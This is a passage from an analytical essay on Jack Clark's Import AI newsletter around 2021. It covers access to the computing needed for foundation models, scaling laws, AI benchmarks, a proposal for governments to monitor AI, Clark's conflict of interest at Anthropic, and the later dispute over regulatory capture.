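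Of these objections, Clark discussed only the one about power, not those about the name, grounding or Stanford's motives. He wrote in issue 263 that some people dislike foundation models "because of how they interact with existing power structures". Five issues later, writing about a critique of the ImageNet dataset, he admitted he felt "a bit grumpy" with critics who write as though there were an obvious way to build systems that need far less data. He evidently expected large models to stay and wanted to change who had them.

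Whittaker also objected to expanding access to the resources for building these models, writing on Twitter that it could increase the power of "the few companies that gatekeep these resources". In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), published late that year, she argued that the industry's dominance of AI research had put critical researchers in a treacherous position, even inside universities. If academics can study large models only with a technology company's computers, they have a reason not to offend that company. Bommasani and Liang said they wanted wider access and less concentration of power in big technology companies, but neither they nor Clark explained how to widen access without paying or depending on those companies.

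### What scaling did to the cost of taking part

Clark's items on scaling help to explain why the gap was widening. In issue 253, in June, he covered an image-recognition model that Google had trained on 3 billion images. It set a record of 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, but he cared more that it reached 84.86% with only ten labelled examples of each category, about 1% of the usual data. Such a model could save a small laboratory a great deal of labelling. But someone has to pay for the first 3 billion images, so the saving depends on a company like Google sharing the model.

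In September, issue 266 reported that Google researchers had found a scaling law for machine translation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of smaller models, that predicts how well a larger one will do. A simple version is

loss = c + a / Nᵖ,

where loss is a measure of the model's errors, N is its number of parameters, c is a floor that no increase in size will get below, and a and p are constants. If p were 0.3, for instance, a model ten times larger would have about half as much loss above the floor, because 10 to the power of 0.3 is roughly 2. Google's researchers found that translation quality depended on the total size of the model and on how they divided it between the part that reads the original sentence and the part that writes the translation.

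Clark concluded that a scaling law gives people more reason to pay for training because it makes the results more predictable. A company can test the formula on cheap models before it spends millions on an expensive one. A university that can't afford the expensive model can mainly use the formula to estimate how well that model would perform. Clark also repeated the researchers' concern that machine-written text could spoil the web as a source of training data. He compared this to environmental damage, in which private actors benefit in the short term and degrade a resource that everyone shares.

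Performance did not always improve predictably with size. In issue 263, Clark covered Google's code-writing models, which had up to 137 billion parameters. Google had tested them on 974 short programming problems, each with test cases to check the answer, and on a larger set of mathematical problems. Performance rose fairly smoothly with size when the researchers fine-tuned the models, but in jumps when they gave them only a few examples in a prompt. Clark found this "kind of good, kind of scary", because new abilities could appear in "a kind of janky, sudden manner". The scoring may explain some of the jumps, since a program that is almost right still fails its tests. Even so, a developer could predict a model's average error and still be surprised by what it could do. This is what the Stanford report meant by emergence, and Clark explained it better here than in his item on the report.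 Such surprises also strengthen his case about access, because outsiders without a large model can't look for them.

### Mistral and Clark's own position

A week after the workshop, in issue 264, Clark returned to the subject of power and "who has it and who doesn't". He wrote that universities had less influence over AI than companies did because they didn't build large models. Stanford researchers were trying to change that with Mistral, open-source software for training language models (unrelated to the later French company Mistral AI). They also released ten models trained with it, five in each of two sizes, along with snapshots from different points in training. Clark compared this to a biologist handing out petri dishes of similar organisms with a detailed record of how each had evolved.

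With five models of the same size, researchers can check whether an odd behaviour is a general feature or an accident of one training run, which nobody could do with a single copy of GPT-3. But as Clark noted, these were only "GPT-2 scale things". The larger size has about 350 million parameters, so GPT-3 is some 500 times bigger. Free software removed one obstacle for universities but didn't lower their computing costs.

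Eleuther had got further with help from Google, whose chips it used to train GPT-J. In issue 253, Clark called it "quite mysterious" that Google was providing some of the computing for such projects without really acknowledging it. Stella Biderman, one of Eleuther's lead researchers, told Tech Brew that industry control of research had once led doctors to endorse cigarettes. Yet her group's best-known model at the time depended on a large company's generosity. GPT-J is equally good evidence for Clark's view that more actors could take part and Whittaker's view that the companies would still control access.

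Clark had an interest of his own through Anthropic, which Bommasani and Liang named among the startups "heavily prioritizing" foundation models. He did not mention the company in his item on the report, though his readers already knew about it. Anthropic was literally part of his remedy, because it was one more organisation that could build these models. But a well-funded private laboratory doesn't help a university that can't afford to train such a model, and it competes with universities for researchers.

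His later record suggests that he meant what he said about access. In February 2024 he warned lawmakers in Washington that academia would fall behind without billions in public money for computing, as Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. The position posed little risk to Anthropic, since academics with public computers would be unlikely to threaten its business, but he had held it for years.

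Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that as industry's lead in computing grew, purely academic teams became less common in the research that needs the most computing, especially on foundation models. They expected universities to play a smaller part in advancing such work. Hiring may also be part of the explanation, since the big technology companies had been recruiting AI researchers since around 2012, as the AI Now Institute points out. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) still uses Stanford's term "foundation models", and notes that much AI research now needs data and computing "on an enormous scale".

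## Measuring AI, and what the new job changed in the newsletter

Throughout the year, Clark returned to better tests as a way to address the gap between the companies and everyone else. Tests were cheaper than giving more people the means to build large models, and they would at least show people who couldn't build the models what the models could do. In issue 251 he called benchmarking "the key to understanding where we are" with AI, and by September he was asking governments to take it up.

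### Tests that wear out

Once most models score near the maximum on a benchmark, nobody can tell from the scores which model is better or how fast the field is moving. In issue 262 Clark warned that new systems "rapidly saturate existing evaluation schemes". He was writing about KLUE, a set of eight tests for Korean-language systems modelled on an English benchmark called GLUE. The tasks include sorting texts by topic, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and keeping track of what a person wants during a conversation. Naver, which developed the Korean-language model HyperCLOVA, also had people on the KLUE team.

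Phy-Q, which Clark covered in issue 265, is an example of a benchmark that leaves AI systems plenty of room to improve. Australian researchers built it from the game Angry Birds to test whether a system understands, for instance, that round things roll. On its measure of generalisation, twenty human volunteers scored 0.828, the best AI system scored about 0.20, and a program that moved at random scored 0.04.

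Dynaboard, the subject of an item in issue 251, was an attempt at a test that would not wear out so fast. Researchers at Facebook and Stanford had built it on an earlier project, Dynabench, in which people probe the uploaded models for weaknesses and their attempts become new test data. Dynaboard added several measures, such as accuracy, speed and fairness, and let users decide how much each should count. In a simplified version with two measures,

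score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × fairness,

where w is the weight on accuracy. Suppose model A scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for fairness, and model B scores 80 for both. With equal weights, B wins by 80 to 75. If w is 0.8, A wins by 84 to 80. The ranking depends on what the user cares about, and for a system that affects the public, that is partly a political question.

### The proposal to governments

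Clark made the political case for measuring AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), written with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments, which could have seen them coming because researchers had worked on the underlying technology for more than a decade. Governments already relied on figures for inflation and traffic, but for AI they mostly convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard.

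They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continually to detect changes. They wanted governments to do both for AI products already in use, checking them for bias, robustness (whether they keep working in unfamiliar conditions) and possible misuse.

They also wanted governments to follow research. Officials could count papers by subject, track benchmark scores, and watch the supply of computing, data and talent. They suggested comparing progress on ImageNet with progress on two harder versions, one made of photographs that current systems misclassify and the other of cartoons, sculptures and similar depictions of the same objects. If scores rose much faster on the original than on the others, the accuracy of image recognition would be improving faster than its reliability. A government could look more closely at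 fields it cared about, such as medical diagnosis for Britain's National Health Service, or software that attacks other software.

Some fields had no good test. Amazon held an annual contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items off shelves. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, the company dropped the contest because it was disappointed with the progress. They thought governments might fund better tests for robots, since progress in robotics could affect both factory jobs and military power.

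Under the proposal, governments would set the aims and keep the core data and tools, but could hire universities or companies for parts of the technical work. Whittlestone and Clark thought in-house teams would produce results policymakers could use and leave the state with staff who understood the technology. They proposed that officials examine what an ordinary customer could buy, and did not ask for access to companies' secrets.

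They expected six main benefits. Governments could check whether products obeyed regulations, and could push companies to compete on fairness by publishing rankings, much like the Energy Star labels for efficient appliances. Governments could also set common standards for assessing a system's impact, so that industry did not "mark their own work". They could compare their country with others, see which research needed money, and get early warning of trouble. Since a language model's abilities grow with the computing used to train it, a government that knew who was using the most would know roughly who was about to have a powerful model, including, eventually, Anthropic.

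### Auditing facial recognition

The paper's most detailed example is bias in facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems and found they worked less consistently for some combinations of gender and skin type than others. IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems, found large demographic disparities, and published an extra 1,200 pages of technical analysis.

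Both were periodic audits, but companies keep changing their products, so a system that passes in March may have new training data by June. Whittlestone and Clark therefore proposed that governments run such tests continuously, using existing photo collections to avoid gathering new images that might invade people's privacy. Regulators would learn which products broke a known standard, and companies would have a reason to fix disparities before somebody published them.

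The example is good, but it doesn't wholly favour the state. A small academic project acted before the state did and made a large company change its product. However, Gender Shades notes that it built on a dataset and methods from NIST, so public measurement had made the private audit easier.

The main danger they admitted was that a government might set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and produces figures nobody uses. They recommended starting with small pilot projects that answered a request from a particular department. They also conceded that numbers alone could not capture a technology's effects on society. They said much less about how a government might misuse its new knowledge. They counted greater government influence over AI as a benefit, and thought monitoring could give a country "a strategic edge" in security.

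### Public testing since then

Several governments now do some of this work. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside NIST, and the European Union's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models. All three employ their own technical staff, as the proposal suggested. The British and American bodies have gone further on access, since companies have let them test some models before release. But all three concentrate on the most capable models and their dangers. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted routine audits of ordinary products and data on how AI is spreading through the economy, which governments have been slower to provide.

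*The Closing Window* (2026) still lists tracking AI capabilities among the things governments need to do. Its proposal is stricter, with mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks so that governments know when to restrain development. It also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, as Clark complained in 2021.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, the private sector would pay for measurement schemes that served "narrow commercial interests". Clark, now Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit, leads a private body that does research of this kind, the Anthropic Institute. It brings together three of the company's research teams to tell the public what they learn about AI's effects. The institute may do excellent work, and its staff can see things that outsiders can't, but the argument Clark made with Whittlestone is a reason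 for governments to check that work.

### What was new in the newsletter

The most obvious change after May 2021 was that Import AI carried job advertisements for Anthropic, beginning with the founding notice. Clark also wrote about his other projects. In issue 251 he asked readers to try the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, a project he co-chaired, and urged employees of big technology companies to comment anonymously so that lobbyists didn't "have all the fun". In issue 265 he announced the monitoring paper and invited readers in government to contact him. In issue 269 he offered contractors more than $100 an hour to find measures of AI ethics and alignment for the AI Index and to improve its tool for ranking countries.

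Clark took up both the OECD project and the AI Index while he was at OpenAI and continued them at Anthropic, so the work in these items did not begin as a new company's policy campaign. By May 2021 the OECD project had been going for a year and a half, and Clark's biography dates his work on the AI Index from 2017.

Clark also still covered work from OpenAI, his former employer. In issue 262 he wrote about a study of the biases of OpenAI's CLIP and its possible use in surveillance. He told readers it was "one of the last things I worked on at OpenAI" and that he was glad to see it published. It was good to disclose this in the item itself, where readers could take it into account.

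In the same issue, Clark criticized AI21 Labs, the Israeli company that had just released a rival to GPT-3, writing that its paper and blog posts contained little about making the model safe or controllable. He quoted the company's co-chief executive, Yoav Shoham, saying that AI21 took misuse "extremely seriously" and had put measures in place against harms that had plagued others. Clark couldn't tell which harms Shoham meant. As far as he could see, the main safeguard was a cap on how much text a customer could generate, with manual approval for larger uses.

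Clark's criticism looks fair on the evidence he gives, but it is also what one would expect from the co-founder of a competitor whose selling point was safety. He doesn't mention Anthropic in the item, or that he and Shoham co-authored that year's AI Index report, though that connection might have made him gentler. About a month later, in issue 266, he applied much the same standard to DeepMind, a far stronger competitor. DeepMind had found that its methods for making language models less toxic also tended to filter out harmless text about marginalised groups, and Clark praised it for not shying away from the problem.

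Issue 266 was also the first with a column by Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which Clark edited and called an experiment. Gupta began with NarxCare, software that scores American patients' risk of drug addiction. It had given a woman a high score because opioid prescriptions for her two rescue dogs were in her name, and she was refused care. The company had not published its method. Later columns covered a remote-controlled assassination in Iran, a review that found usable tools in only 39 of 169 publications on responsible AI, and a paper on which kinds of institution could govern AI.

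Gupta was more interested than Clark usually was in how a system can harm an individual, and NarxCare is the kind of product that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test. The newsletter had already run a guest section in January, when Matthew van der Merwe was writing one on AI policy.

### Before and after

Issues 265 to 269, from September and October 2021, have the same format as issues 229 to 231, from the weeks around Clark's departure from OpenAI, including the guest section and the closing story. Clark was equally willing to criticise other companies in both periods, and his attack on Google in December 2020 was much harsher than anything he wrote about AI21.

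His favourite themes are older than either group. When he used "chiplomacy" in issue 266, he referred readers back to issue 181, and he traced "the industrialization of AI" to issue 182. Both earlier issues appeared about a year before he left OpenAI.

Eight issues are enough to show that the new job brought no visible break in form or subject, but too few to show a gradual change of emphasis, because each issue depends heavily on which papers came out that week. They are even less useful for detecting what Clark chose to leave out. That would require comparing his choice of stories, and his praise and criticism of each company, with the news available to him over the year before the move and the year after.

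Clark expected the larger changes to come later. In January 2022, he told readers in *Import AI 279* (Clark, 2022) that the newsletter would get "weirder, more specific, and hopefully more valuable", and that he was preparing a collection of its stories. That issue still followed the old pattern, without a guest column. In its story, players of a tower-defence game discover that they have been commanding real soldiers.

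Clark had an obvious conflict of interest in 2021, and he had told readers about it. He assessed his competitors and urged governments to act on AI while helping to run an AI company. The monitoring paper lists his affiliation as Anthropic on its first page and thanks Dario Amodei for comments. He was less careful about individual items, as with AI21, and readers can easily forget a general disclosure while reading a particular story. Still, they could check the papers he linked to and judge him by his long record. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in March 2025 that he tends to ignore dramatic forecasts from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that Import AI made him take Clark more seriously than many other sources.

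### Second thoughts about GPT-2

In June 2024, Clark looked back at the release of GPT-2 five years earlier. OpenAI had at first published only part of the model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that all of this happened, but later than he and his colleagues expected, with much better models, and so far with less serious effects. He suspected that holding GPT-2 back had encouraged others to copy it. He also thought attempts at control had been hopeless. He estimated, roughly and with deliberate caution, that training such a model cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024.

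He concluded from this that people who are sure of a future danger tend to propose giving a regulator a great deal of power, and that governments seldom give power back. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote. He had come to distrust proposals to license AI development, create new bureaucracies that could obstruct its use, or make large open-source models harder to release. But he allowed that significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.

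He kept one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress. He argued that this would be useful whichever forecast turned out to be right. He and his colleagues had published this central idea at OpenAI almost two years before he left, which is the strongest evidence that the 2021 paper was not simply a product of his new job. But his warning also applies to his own proposal. Measuring a product is a government power too, though a lesser one than forbidding it, and a regulator that wants to forbid products will need the measurements. The 2021 paper had suggested that an ambitious government might create a whole new department for this work.

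### The charge of regulatory capture

The argument about Clark's motives reached the White House in October 2025. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) published a speech in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid. He also called Anthropic's latest model "excellent at coding", a kind of remark he couldn't have made in 2021, when the company had nothing to sell. He wanted the public to force companies like his to disclose data on AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and details of models that misbehave.

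David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

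According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, and that it had supported SB 53, a Californian law that requires transparency from AI developers, only because Congress had not acted. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules now could prevent the kind of restrictive regulation the nuclear industry got.

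A week later, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption and had tens of thousands of startups as customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, at least for this law. SB 53 applies to Anthropic and its largest competitors, who can all afford to publish a safety policy. Clark's 2024 essay also counts against Sacks, because it argued against requiring a licence to develop AI, the rule that an established company trying to keep others out would most want. But Anthropic does benefit when customers and lawmakers think of safety as its speciality, and it was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, so its support could be both sincere and good for its business.

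Axios (2025), in *New AI battle*, asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear while spending billions to advance AI, and whether Sacks was in any position to complain about capture when he and others on the White House team came from wealthy technology interests. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety is just a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want AI to go faster.

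The accusation came back in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict these models, but Anthropic had not. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban and denied trying to protect Anthropic's closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).
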